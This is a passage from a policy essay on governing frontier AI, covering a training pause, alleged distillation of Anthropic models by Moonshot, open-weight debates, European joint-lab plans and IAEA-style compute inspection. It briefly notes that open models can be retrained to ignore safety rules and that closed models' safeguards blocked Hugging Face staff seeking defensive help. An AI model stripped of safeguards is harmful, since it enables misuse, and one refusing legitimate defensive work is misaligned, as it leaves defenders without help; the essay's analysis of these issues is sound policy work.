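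A pause would change this more for the next dangerous capability than for the first. If the project stops training when it finds the hacking capability, it can still use the existing model for defence, and competitors may need longer to catch up because they have nothing newer to copy. But the project's lead shrinks as competitors keep working. If it is 5 months ahead and pauses for 3, defenders get only 2 months' warning of the next capability. If it pauses for more than 5 months, a competitor may reach that capability first, and if it publishes the weights immediately, defenders get no warning.

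Pilz and colleagues think a coordinated pause is likely to work only while few developers can reach the dangerous level. A longer pause would probably need worldwide coordination and strict oversight of chips. An exclusive project therefore can't safely stop until the ban on outside training works.

### Kimi K3 and the argument over copying

In February 2026, Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of distilling its models on a large scale. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*) and more than 3.4 million to Moonshot (reported in Hamit 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). In April, a US House committee advanced a bill to list and sanction companies that extract American models, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in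 June that existing export controls didn't cover the practice.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights on 27 July. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions the day before and said officials were finding watermarks of American models in Chinese ones.

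The accusation is plausible, but the public evidence for it is weak. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who complain of a lack of evidence and praise the model's technical innovations. Kimi K3 came out only 37 days after Fable 5, and Anthropic had blocked Fable for part of that time, which left little time for Fable to have been K3's main source. Moonshot might still have used Fable in a late stage of training, since Anthropic says MiniMax once switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that its gains came from changes to the model's architecture.

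The quantities of data involved suggest that distillation can't replace pretraining. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million alleged exchanges produced 2,000 tokens (fragments of words), the total would be 6.8 billion. Alibaba used 18 trillion tokens to pretrain Qwen2.5 in 2024, about 2,600 times as many. But a few billion well-chosen tokens could help a lot in later training, when a model learns to write code or use tools. Even so, Wildeford notes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that another model's answers can interact unpredictably with a developer's own training and don't always improve the result.

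Some of the best evidence that distillation matters comes from attempts to stop it. By September, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation campaigns. That month the NSA and two other US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models since at least 2024, according to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026). In November, anonymous sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* said that better safeguards had helped to delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and had slowed Moonshot down. They also said that Moonshot began to distil models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to copy. Each company's safeguards therefore do less to slow copying when a competitor with a similar model has weaker ones.

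Chip rules may slow the followers further. Since 19 November, the United States has required licences for data centres abroad that give Chinese companies access to more than roughly 750 H100s' worth of advanced American chips. Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas computing power would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that analysts expect the Chinese lag to grow in the near term. These measures could lengthen the adaptation buffer without a joint project, although Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, four days after the rule took effect.

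### Restrictions and the industry's reply

In June the US government also restricted American models, ordering Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by blocking both models for all customers. The reported reason for the order was a warning from Amazon researchers that users could get around the models' safety measures, according to Newswav's *‘Dangerous’ AI ban could leave US defenses exposed, experts warn*. The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (2026) reports that security experts, including signatories from Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom, called the order dangerous because it took the tools away from defenders.

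Anthropic later released new versions of Fable, but a similar order could affect any international project based in the United States. Scientists from the other founding countries would also be foreign nationals, so unless the treaty ruled it out, such an order could deny them access to a model that their governments had helped to pay for.

SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considered blocking Chinese open-weight models in 2025. The administration was reportedly reviving the idea on 20 July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

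Four days later, 25 companies published a letter against premature restrictions on open models. Nvidia's chief executive joined the campaign with his first post on X, which called for both open and closed frontier models (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). The list of signers eventually grew to 235 companies (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Google and OpenAI signed a day late, and Anthropic isn't on the list. Many signers had something to gain. Nvidia, for instance, publishes open models partly to sell more chips.

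### Companies that changed their minds

Open release is also a business decision, and companies can reverse it. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years but kept Muse Spark closed. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2, withheld those of GPT-3 and returned to open weights with gpt-oss. Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8-Max model while letting people use a small version freely. These examples come from an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which @IT summarises.

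RedMonk suggests that the reason may be money. Training a large model is expensive, and a company that gives it away needs another source of income, such as advertising, chips or cloud services. Moonshot and DeepSeek have less income of this kind than Google or Nvidia. Not every company is closing its models, though. Amazon published its Ergo model in December. RedMonk also found that Chinese developers usually publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers often take more than 100 days.

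If the main Chinese developers stopped publishing model weights, defenders would have more time before new capabilities became freely available. But the delay would depend on a few companies' finances, and any well-funded developer could end it by publishing a strong model.

### Arguments for and against open weights

The industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026) gives the main arguments for openness. Hospitals, universities and small companies can adapt a good model without training one, and keep their data on their own computers. Several suppliers can offer the same model, which lowers prices. Outside researchers can look for flaws that the developer missed. The signers also fear that a few closed models would become "single points of failure", because a breach or mistake at one company could affect everyone who relies on it.

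Some of these advantages have already mattered. When hackers attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, its staff asked closed frontier models for help, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff used Z.ai's open GLM model instead. Open weights also protect users from governments, because an order like the one in June could not switch off a model that a foreign bank runs on its own machines. This matters to countries that distrust both the American government and American companies. In July, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Brazil, agreed in Shanghai to set up a separate AI organisation, while Xi Jinping presented China as the champion of openness.

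The signers admit that modified versions of an open model are hard to trace. Anyone with enough hardware can retrain an open model to ignore its safety rules. Distillation has a similar effect, because a student model can learn a teacher model's skills without its safeguards. OpenAI has warned that this could allow more misuse in biology and chemistry.

The letter's comparison with open-source software misses an important difference. Volunteers who find a flaw in a program can publish a fix that protects the users who install it. If researchers find that an open model can help someone make a pathogen, they can publish a safer version, but a terrorist will keep the old one. Outside researchers also don't always need the weights. Pilz and colleagues recommend giving trusted researchers controlled access, although the developer or its government can withdraw it.

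The case for openness is strongest where defenders can use the same capability to protect themselves, as they often can in computer security. It is much weaker in biology, where a model that helps design a toxin may do little to help find a cure. A reasonable policy would test each new model for dangerous capabilities and delay open release only for models that have them. An exclusive project would apply the same secrecy to every frontier model, and would remove much of the competition and outside scrutiny that open models provide.

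### The first day of a monopoly

Suppose every government had agreed to ban frontier training outside the project from 3 December 2026, and every company obeyed. Anyone with the weights and enough chips could still run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was only 93 days behind the frontier, as well as the GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen and Ergo models. The project also could not recover stolen secrets or the answers that other developers had already collected from closed models.

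Outsiders could also improve the open models. Adding 10% to Kimi K2.5's training, for example, would take about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the Consortium's limit of 10²⁴ and would be legal if the limit counted only new training. If it also counted the original training, any further training would be illegal, even a tiny amount done by a student on one rented machine, and governments would have to police thousands of people instead of a few companies.

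The ban wouldn't end distillation either. A developer who uses an open model as the teacher doesn't need an account with another company, so nobody can spot suspicious requests or block them. The student model could be small enough to run on much cheaper hardware. Distillation would therefore spread existing abilities, even if it created few new ones.

Open-weight models would also improve while governments negotiated a ban on new frontier training. If Moonshot kept releasing a major model every six months during two years of talks, it would release four more before the ban began. Developers who expected a ban might hurry to publish their best models before it took effect. The ban could then delay more capable models, but defenders would still have to be ready for any model that people could already download.

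## A joint laboratory that competes with private ones

A joint laboratory could leave everyone else free to build frontier models. Its members would not have to enforce a ban or merge companies, and would need only money, chips and staff. But at least nine developers were already within about eight months of the frontier in 2026, so governments would be paying for another version of a product that companies already sell.

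Sastry and colleagues write that a shared facility could provide computing power for any large AI project, develop AI for clean energy or medical research, or study how to understand and control AI. It would compete with the leading companies only if it also built general-purpose models, which the two most detailed plans of this kind propose.

### The plan for a European "CERN for AI"

In 2025 the Center for Future Generations published a blueprint for a joint laboratory that would specialise in trustworthy general-purpose AI. Its staff would study how models work and how to make them reliable, scale up the most promising methods, apply the results to social problems and develop suitable hardware. The laboratory wouldn't have to lead the field at first, but it should be able to help the European economy from the start and eventually advance the frontier.

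The think tank estimates that the laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. Most of this would come from the EU, member countries and large companies, and the laboratory could also earn some money by licensing its technology and renting out computing power.

The European laboratory would be modelled partly on ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, which pays outside teams instead of employing its own scientists. The laboratory's programme directors would have similar freedom to fund universities and companies. It would also have a permanent in-house staff, because turning a discovery into a large model takes people who work closely together, and because some of the work would be too sensitive to share.

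The laboratory would therefore have layered security. Outside partners could join the open projects, while sensitive ones stayed in-house, and protection for weights and new algorithms would get stricter as the models became more capable. Countries could also join at different levels, so a new member wouldn't automatically get the most sensitive technology. The initial members would be EU and EEA countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. These initial members would keep final control through a board of representatives, advised by two expert boards, one on the laboratory's mission and one on scaling and releasing models.

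The laboratory would be a Joint Undertaking, a kind of public-private partnership that the EU can create under its existing treaties. This would be quicker than negotiating a new treaty, but less permanent. Hoos and Irgens point out that CERN's treaty guarantees its funding for decades.

### What Europe has set up

In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen said in Paris that she wanted to "replicate the success of CERN in Geneva". When a reporter asked about a role for Switzerland, which hosts CERN, a Commission spokeswoman said the initiative was normally for EU countries and the reference to CERN was symbolic, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*.

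Much of the Commission's effort has gone into computing power. Its AI Factories give start-ups and academics access to public supercomputers. The Center for Future Generations calculated that €400 million, the most the EU would invest in computing for one factory, would buy about 5,000 of Nvidia's best chips. OpenAI was building clusters of more than 100,000 at the time. Five planned "gigafactories" would have over 100,000 chips each, but according to Agence Europe's *Commission joins forces with EIB to make first artificial intelligence 'gigafactories' reality*, the Commission still hadn't opened the formal call for projects in December 2025. The Commission also launched RAISE, a programme for AI in science, with a pilot budget of €107 million, according to the European Office of Cyprus's *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'*.

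In June 2026 the Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages (Pala 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). The prize was up to 2.5% of the capacity of the EU's public supercomputers for one year, according to aicentral's *Sovereign Compute*. Even if these supercomputers had 100,000 chips as fast as an H100, which is a generous assumption, EUROPA's share would be at most 2,500 chips. Those could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, less than half of what OpenAI probably used to train GPT-5. The model could be very useful to speakers of Maltese or Estonian, but it is unlikely to be at the frontier in 2027.

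The closest thing to a joint European laboratory is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). It seems to have grown out of a plan by France, Germany and the European Commission for a "Frontier AI Initiative". In *Frontier AI initiative*, the Center for Future Generations expected the project to start in the first quarter of 2026 as the best-funded non-profit of its kind in the world. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that its funding, location and leadership were still undecided in February. The Élysée announced the launch on 2 December in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The founders are the Commission, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027.

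EFAI is small. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* reports that the French presidency values the resources for EFAI's first phase at over €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chip designer AMD and the German company Schwarz Digits, have pledged €800 million of this over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. That averages €160 million a year, while the 2025 blueprint called for more than €10 billion a year in total. The 30 or so projects that companies presented at the same Paris summit are worth more than €3 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

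The seven governments are also considering providing 100 million hours of chip time a year, enough to run about 11,400 chips constantly. If these were as fast as H100s, a year's supply would be about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice what GPT-5 probably took to train. But it would have to cover every experiment and every team, and it is less than 1% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Libnanews adds that a lot depends on which machines the governments offer and whether researchers can use enough of them together.

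EFAI may not try to build such a model anyway. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as a way to rely less on American and Chinese providers, but its planned research is mostly about what might come after today's language models. This research includes models that predict how a physical scene will change, new learning methods, simulation and tools for scientists. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* also reports that the lab aims to go beyond current technology. This is a sensible use of a small budget, because the founders can't outspend OpenAI but might find something OpenAI has overlooked. If today's methods are enough to reach AGI, though, EFAI will have little influence on how it arrives.

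EFAI also differs from CERN on several of the features that Hoos and Irgens think made CERN successful:

| CERN | EFAI |
|---|---|
| A treaty between governments | A consortium of states under EU rules, which owns a non-profit company |
| Public money only | €800 million from private partners |
| Stable funding for decades | Private pledges for five years |
| People and equipment in one place | Chip time pooled from several countries |

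Some of these differences matter less for AI than for physics. An accelerator takes decades to build and use, while an AI chip is out of date within a few years, so speed may matter more than permanence. Private funding is a bigger concern, since AMD would benefit if the laboratory wrote its software for AMD's chips. The founders want both open science and profitable spin-off companies, and haven't yet decided on what terms they will publish results, models or weights.

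### The case for pooling resources

The multinational blueprint from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is more ambitious. Its 29 contributors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Holger Hoos. They doubt that any of the bridge powers can keep up with the United States and China on its own. If these countries rely on foreign AI, its owners could cut them off, raise prices or copy their data, but without it their economies and armed forces could fall behind.

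Pooling helps most with training, because the cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people will use it. If ten countries share a $6.6 billion training run equally, each pays $660 million and all of them get the model. They save much less on running it, since that cost rises with the number of users in each country. The blueprint projects these costs:

| Year | Leading training run | Leading computing cluster |
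|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

The projections start from xAI's spending and assume that the cost of a leading run grows 2.4-fold a year and that of a cluster 1.9-fold. They leave out salaries, and a developer may need several runs a year. They are also very sensitive to the growth rate. Center for Future Generations puts growth in the cost of developing a frontier model at 3.5-fold a year, which would bring the 2028 run to about $21 billion. At the blueprint's 2.4-fold rate, a leading run would cost $38 billion in 2030, while MacAskill expects $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Several rich countries could afford $38 billion together, but no coalition of bridge powers is likely to spend $1 trillion on one model.

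Chips are harder to find than money. The blueprint counts the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s in the United States in October 2025, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7 combined. The American figure must be far too low, because Epoch estimates that OpenAI alone had access to 1.7 million by the end of that year. The blueprint's numbers come from a list of known clusters, so the ratios between countries are more useful than the totals. By this count, the United States had almost 14 times as much computing power as the other six G7 countries combined.

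At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, the 79,000 chips could complete a training run the size of GPT-5's in about 24 days, or one the size of Grok 4's in six months. So the six countries have enough chips to train a frontier model. But universities, companies and weather services already use many of them. If the partnership got a tenth of the chips, the GPT-5 run would take eight months, and no chips would be left for the experiments that make such a run worth doing.

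The five gigafactories could add 500,000 chips, bringing the total to a little over half of the American figure for 2025. The United States will have many more by the time the gigafactories open. The blueprint accepts that bridge powers can't match American spending and recommends betting on methods that need less of it. Moonshot's success with about a tenth of GPT-5's training compute makes this more plausible, although Moonshot may have had help from American models in a way that a law-abiding public laboratory couldn't copy.

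The argument about talent is weaker than it looks. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and the blueprint suggests that bridge powers could "call home" many of them. But that figure would include a Canadian who has worked in California for 20 years, and citations are a poor measure of the ability to run a huge training job. Good salaries and a worthwhile mission would probably attract some excellent people, but a laboratory would need enough of them at once. The blueprint itself points out that Meta struggled to reach the frontier despite having plenty of chips and data.

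Pooling would save the least on ordinary text, since most of it is already public. The main expense is paying experts to write and check examples, and members could share that cost. They might also contribute government or industrial data that American companies can't get.

### Why not use open models?

Bridge powers can already download models that are only months behind the frontier. The blueprint puts this lag at 3 months for certain capabilities and more than 6 months overall. It gives four reasons why following the leaders in this way isn't enough.

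Foreign owners can limit how others use their models. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 showed that closed models are vulnerable to this. Open models are much safer from such limits, but their licences can still forbid some uses. Meta's Llama licence, for example, ruled out most military uses, and a defence ministry may not want to depend on breaking a licence.

Governments may also stop companies from publishing the weights of their best models once those models become dangerous enough, which would widen the gap between open and closed models. No government had done this by December 2026, but the American government had considered restrictions. This risk is a good reason to have a backup, even if open models are good enough now.

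The blueprint also predicts that a few companies will dominate, because training is expensive and serving another customer is cheap. Since then, more developers have come close to the frontier and competed intensely, which is evidence against that prediction. There is little sign of a monopoly yet, though a public laboratory might be needed to prevent one later.

The last reason is that following can be a bigger disadvantage than it seems. Leaders earn money that pays for their next model, while every business in a following country works with slightly worse tools. Staying close behind also takes continual investment, and if AI starts to do AI research better than people, the gap could widen quickly. This is probably the most important of the four reasons, but it also counts against the partnership. A public laboratory that stayed six months behind would give its members roughly the same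 tools as the open models, at a cost of billions. A better argument for it would be that members could rely on getting the next version.

Even that guarantee has limits. The blueprint acknowledges that, in practice, the chips would come from American companies. An American export ban could stop the laboratory's next model, although the members could threaten to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines in return. Owning the laboratory would still let members refuse to sell it. The Canadian company Cohere bought Aleph Alpha, one of Europe's best-known AI companies, in April 2026, and aicentral observes that private investors have every reason to accept such offers.

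### A test from business strategy

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) reviews the history of CERN and sorts the many proposals for a "CERN for AI" into five concepts. Because people disagree about what such an organisation should be for, RAND suggests comparing the concepts with a tool that companies use before entering a market. Harvard business professor Michael Porter introduced the tool in 1979, arguing that five forces determine whether an industry is attractive: rivalry between existing firms, the threat of new ones, the threat of substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and of buyers.

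Two kinds of public body look very different on this test:

| Force | Laboratory that builds frontier models | Institute that tests other developers' models |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | At least nine strong developers | A few public institutes and non-profits |
| New entrants | More each year, as training a given model gets cheaper | Few, because developers limit access |
| Substitutes | Free open-weight models | Developers' tests of their own models |
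| Suppliers | A handful of chip companies | The developers, who can refuse access |
| Buyers | Can easily switch to another model | Governments with few independent sources |

A joint frontier laboratory would enter a crowded market with powerful suppliers and customers who can switch to competitors. A testing institute would face less competition, but could do little if developers refused to cooperate. Governments could require that cooperation by law, but they can't easily make a public model better than its rivals.

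Porter's forces are a test of whether a firm could make a profit, but governments often fund research because no firm could profit from it. CERN, for example, would do very badly on this test. The test is still useful for assessing rivalry and substitutes, since a government gets little for its money if companies already provide the same thing. It is less useful for work such as basic safety research, where the lack of paying customers may be the reason to fund it publicly.

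### The Human Genome Project and Celera

Public consortia have competed with private companies before. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a 15-year plan to read the complete sequence of human DNA, at an expected cost of $3 billion. The United States led it, with laboratories in Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China. In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter launched a company, Celera, that planned to do the job in three years for about $300 million.

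Within months the public project moved its deadline from 2005 to 2003. On 26 June 2000 both sides announced rough drafts together at the White House, which they published in February 2001. The public project finished in April 2003, after the United States had spent about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

Celera was faster and cheaper partly because it came later and could use the public project's data, which scientists had agreed in 1996 to post online for everyone within 24 hours. Celera charged for its own database and restricted what others could do with it. The economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that were in the public domain from the start. She found 20 to 30% less subsequent research and product development on Celera's genes, even though its restrictions lasted only a couple of years. The public project was therefore valuable even without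 clearly winning, because it made sure that nobody could own the result.

An AI laboratory couldn't count on the same success. The human genome is a fixed target, so the sequence stayed useful once it was free. A free AI model falls behind newer models within months, so its developer has to keep paying to build new ones. Open-weight developers also already provide free models, while in 1998 no company was giving away the genome. Celera's arrival also made the public genome project speed up. This did little harm in genetics, but a public AI laboratory that sped up whenever a rival did would be much less careful than its founders intended.

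### ITER and private fusion companies

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is an example of a consortium moving slowly. In November 2006, China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it. They expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the reactor to be switched on in 2016. In 2024, its managers moved the start of research to 2034 and the first experiments with the intended fusion fuel to 2039. The cost has passed €20 billion.

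Private investors have meanwhile put billions into smaller reactors. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, had raised almost $3 billion by August 2025 and planned to start its test reactor in 2027. The reactor uses newer superconductors that allow stronger magnets and a much smaller machine. ITER's members had settled on their design before these superconductors were ready and couldn't easily change it.

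Part of ITER's trouble came from how its members share the work. They supply most of the parts themselves so that each country's industry benefits, but parts from different countries have to fit together, and faults in sections of the reactor vessel led to long repairs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also wants its proposed partnership to accept contributions in kind. Computing time is easier to combine than reactor parts, but the members could still end up with several mismatched clusters, each in the country that insisted on hosting it. To avoid this, the blueprint proposes a few core facilities and a leadership that can act without unanimous agreement.

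ITER has still helped its competitors. Private companies design their reactors using physics established by decades of public experiments, some of it in preparation for ITER. Its orders greatly expanded the production of superconducting wire and gave suppliers experience in work that few had done before. In 2024 it also began a programme to share its knowledge with private companies. But €20 billion is a lot to pay for these side benefits. An 18-year delay would also be far worse in AI, where a model that is a year late may already be obsolete.

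### Does a public laboratory need to lead?

The obvious objection to a joint laboratory is that its members would pay for a model worse than those of the leading companies, and everyone would have one more competing developer to worry about.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative replies that the partnership "need not dominate the frontier to exert meaningful influence". The partnership could still make its members more productive, reduce their dependence on foreign models and strengthen their position in negotiations. It could also do safety research without being in first place. How well this answers the objection depends on which of these benefits a government wants.

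A joint laboratory works best for safety research, because it can study how models reason, or test new ways to control them, on a model that is six months old. Universities usually lack the computing power for this, and companies have little reason to try a safer method that makes a model slower or more expensive. If the laboratory published such a method, the leading companies could adopt it, much as Celera used public genome data. Some safety research does need the newest models, because they may have dangerous abilities that older ones lack. Chatham House points out that CERN's large resources have let it fund and broker research across many countries. A public AI body with a similar role could try to negotiate access to companies' newest models without having to build its own.

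A joint laboratory doesn't have to lead the field to provide public access either. A hospital or tax office needs a reliable model that will still be available next year, and often doesn't need the best one. The Center for Future Generations hopes more trustworthy models would also persuade more European companies to use AI. But an agency that adapted open models and ran them on public computers could serve many of these users at a small fraction of the laboratory's cost.

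For bargaining with foreign AI companies, a joint laboratory is valuable mainly as insurance against the end of good open models. Suppose a country would gain €10 billion a year from the best foreign model, €7 billion from its own laboratory's model and €6 billion from a free open one. Without the laboratory, the foreign company could charge up to €4 billion, the difference between its model and the free one. With the laboratory, it could charge up to €3 billion, so the laboratory improves the deal by only €1 billion a year, perhaps less than it costs. If open releases stopped, the company could charge up to €10 billion without the laboratory and €3 billion with it, so the laboratory would be worth €7 billion a year.

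A joint laboratory that stays behind the leading developers adds fairly little danger as another competitor. If each of nine developers had an independent 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident would be 8.6%, and a tenth developer would raise it to 9.6%. The real increase would probably be smaller, since a follower builds systems like those that others have already tested. But the laboratory could speed up the whole field if it published a breakthrough, and EFAI wants both to find breakthroughs and to practise open science. It would need a rule for withholding results that would make dangerous AI much easier to build.

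The risk is greater if the laboratory catches up. A company a few months ahead of it would have more reason to hurry, and member governments that had spent €30 billion would want their laboratory to win. Founders who care mostly about safety and access could promise never to train a model more capable than the best publicly available one. They would keep most of the benefits that don't depend on leading, and rivals would have less to fear from them. Neither blueprint includes such a promise, and both set reaching the frontier as a goal.

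## International inspection of many developers

Governments could also leave frontier AI development to companies and pay for inspectors instead of a laboratory. An international agency would check what each developer trains and how it uses the results, and could stop work that broke agreed rules. Supporters usually compare this agency with the IAEA. But the first plan to control nuclear technology was much more like an exclusive AGI project, and governments set up the IAEA only after that plan failed.

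### The plan of 1946

In March 1946 a group of American advisers, led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspection alone would not stop countries from secretly building atomic bombs. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what its owners intended. The advisers also doubted that good scientists would want to spend their careers as police. Without them, the inspectors would soon know less than the people they were inspecting.

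The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. This would make cheating much easier to recognise, because a national enrichment plant would break the rules whatever its purpose. The Multinational AGI Consortium would have the same advantage. Any large training run outside it would be illegal, so nobody would have to decide whether a particular run was dangerous.

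The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

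An American-led AGI project could face the same dispute over who gives up what first. China would have to stop frontier training while a body led by its main rival kept the most capable models. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), China has already voiced concern that American calls for slower development, a much milder idea, are a coordinated effort to stop it catching up.

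The IAEA, which opened in 1957, asks governments for much less. Countries keep their own reactors and nuclear material, and the agency checks what they do with them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons accept inspection of all their nuclear material and get help with peaceful uses in return.

### Safeguards step by step

The IAEA calls its checks "safeguards". Each step has a possible counterpart in AI:

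| Step | Nuclear material | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A government lists its nuclear material and the design of each plant | A government lists its large chip clusters, and developers announce big training runs in advance |
| Accounting | Plant operators record all material that arrives, leaves or changes form | Data centres record what chips they have and what the chips compute |
| Inspection | Inspectors weigh material, take samples, and check seals and cameras | Inspectors check chips and records, repeat parts of a training run and test the model |
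| Report | The agency gives its conclusions each year and can refer violations to the UN Security Council | The agency reports to member governments, which can stop a run or cut off chip supplies |

Nuclear inspectors check for missing material by comparing how much a plant should have with how much they measure. A plant that starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 250 kg should have 550 kg left. If inspectors find only 542 kg, 8 kg is missing, which is roughly what the IAEA assumes a country needs for one bomb. This method works less well at large plants, where small measurement errors add up. A plant that handles 8 tonnes a year and measures it to within 1% could lose 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, before anyone could be sure it was missing. The IAEA therefore also relies on cameras and seals.

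Inspectors could do similar sums for computing power. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, a data centre with 100,000 of them can perform about 10²⁶ FLOP a month. If inspectors can account for 99% of that from its records, the remaining 1% is 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the Consortium's entire limit. Chips often sit idle or break down, so gaps of that size would be normal. Inspectors therefore need to find out what the chips did as well as count them.

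A developer could save a copy of the weights at regular intervals during training so that inspectors could check the run. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat the training between one copy and the next, and see whether they got the same result. Suppose the run has 10,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 5% of them. By repeating 60 intervals, or 0.6% of the run, inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. They would need the developer's code and data, and they would have to allow for small random differences between chips. They couldn't use this method to find a run that the developer never declared, so they would still need to account for the chips.

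Inspectors would have to work quickly. The IAEA aims to detect missing weapon-ready plutonium within about a month, but a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours. Occasional visits would be too slow, so inspectors would need monitoring equipment or permanent staff on site. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles is a precedent for permanent staff. Under it, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched one in Utah.

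The agency could inspect national regulators instead of companies. It would then need fewer inspectors, but it would depend on each government to be strict with its own companies. The International Civil Aviation Organization mainly audits national aviation authorities and leaves it to them to check airlines. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compares its proposed Advanced AI Governance Organization with both this body and the IAEA. The proposed organisation would set standards and help countries meet them, and might later monitor compliance.

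### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Stolen plutonium shows up as a shortfall when inspectors compare a facility's stock with its records. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so inspectors could check it every day and never notice the theft. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, which a thief could copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 21 minutes.

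Someone misusing a downloaded model may also need too few chips for inspectors to find, since even Kimi K3 can run on a single machine. Inspectors could still watch for large training runs, or for a company using thousands of chips to automate AI research.

The agency would have to keep lowering its compute thresholds and inspect more developers each year, because the computing power needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, by contrast, has stayed about the same for decades.

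AI inspectors would also be less sure what to look for than nuclear inspectors, who look for materials such as plutonium that have the same physical properties in every country. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a very capable model is safe. In November 2026, AISI warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. An inspector could therefore confirm that a company had followed every rule without knowing whether the rules were enough to make its models safe.

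The most serious difference is political. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require inspections in the five countries that tested a nuclear bomb before 1967, although all five have allowed some. The equivalent countries in AI are the United States and China, whose companies include every developer near the frontier. An agency that exempted them would have almost nothing important to inspect. Ho and colleagues think that monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult, but that the great powers might accept some of it because they share an interest in safety.

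Even the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the Gulf War of 1991, though part of it was at a site inspectors had visited regularly. North Korea left the agency in 1994 and tested a bomb in 2006. According to Quartz, by 2019 the IAEA was struggling to keep up with its inspections because its budget had fallen and nuclear technology had become easier to get. These failures are a reason to expect only modest results from inspection, though Iraq and North Korea would probably have had even more freedom without it.

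### OpenAI's proposal of 2023

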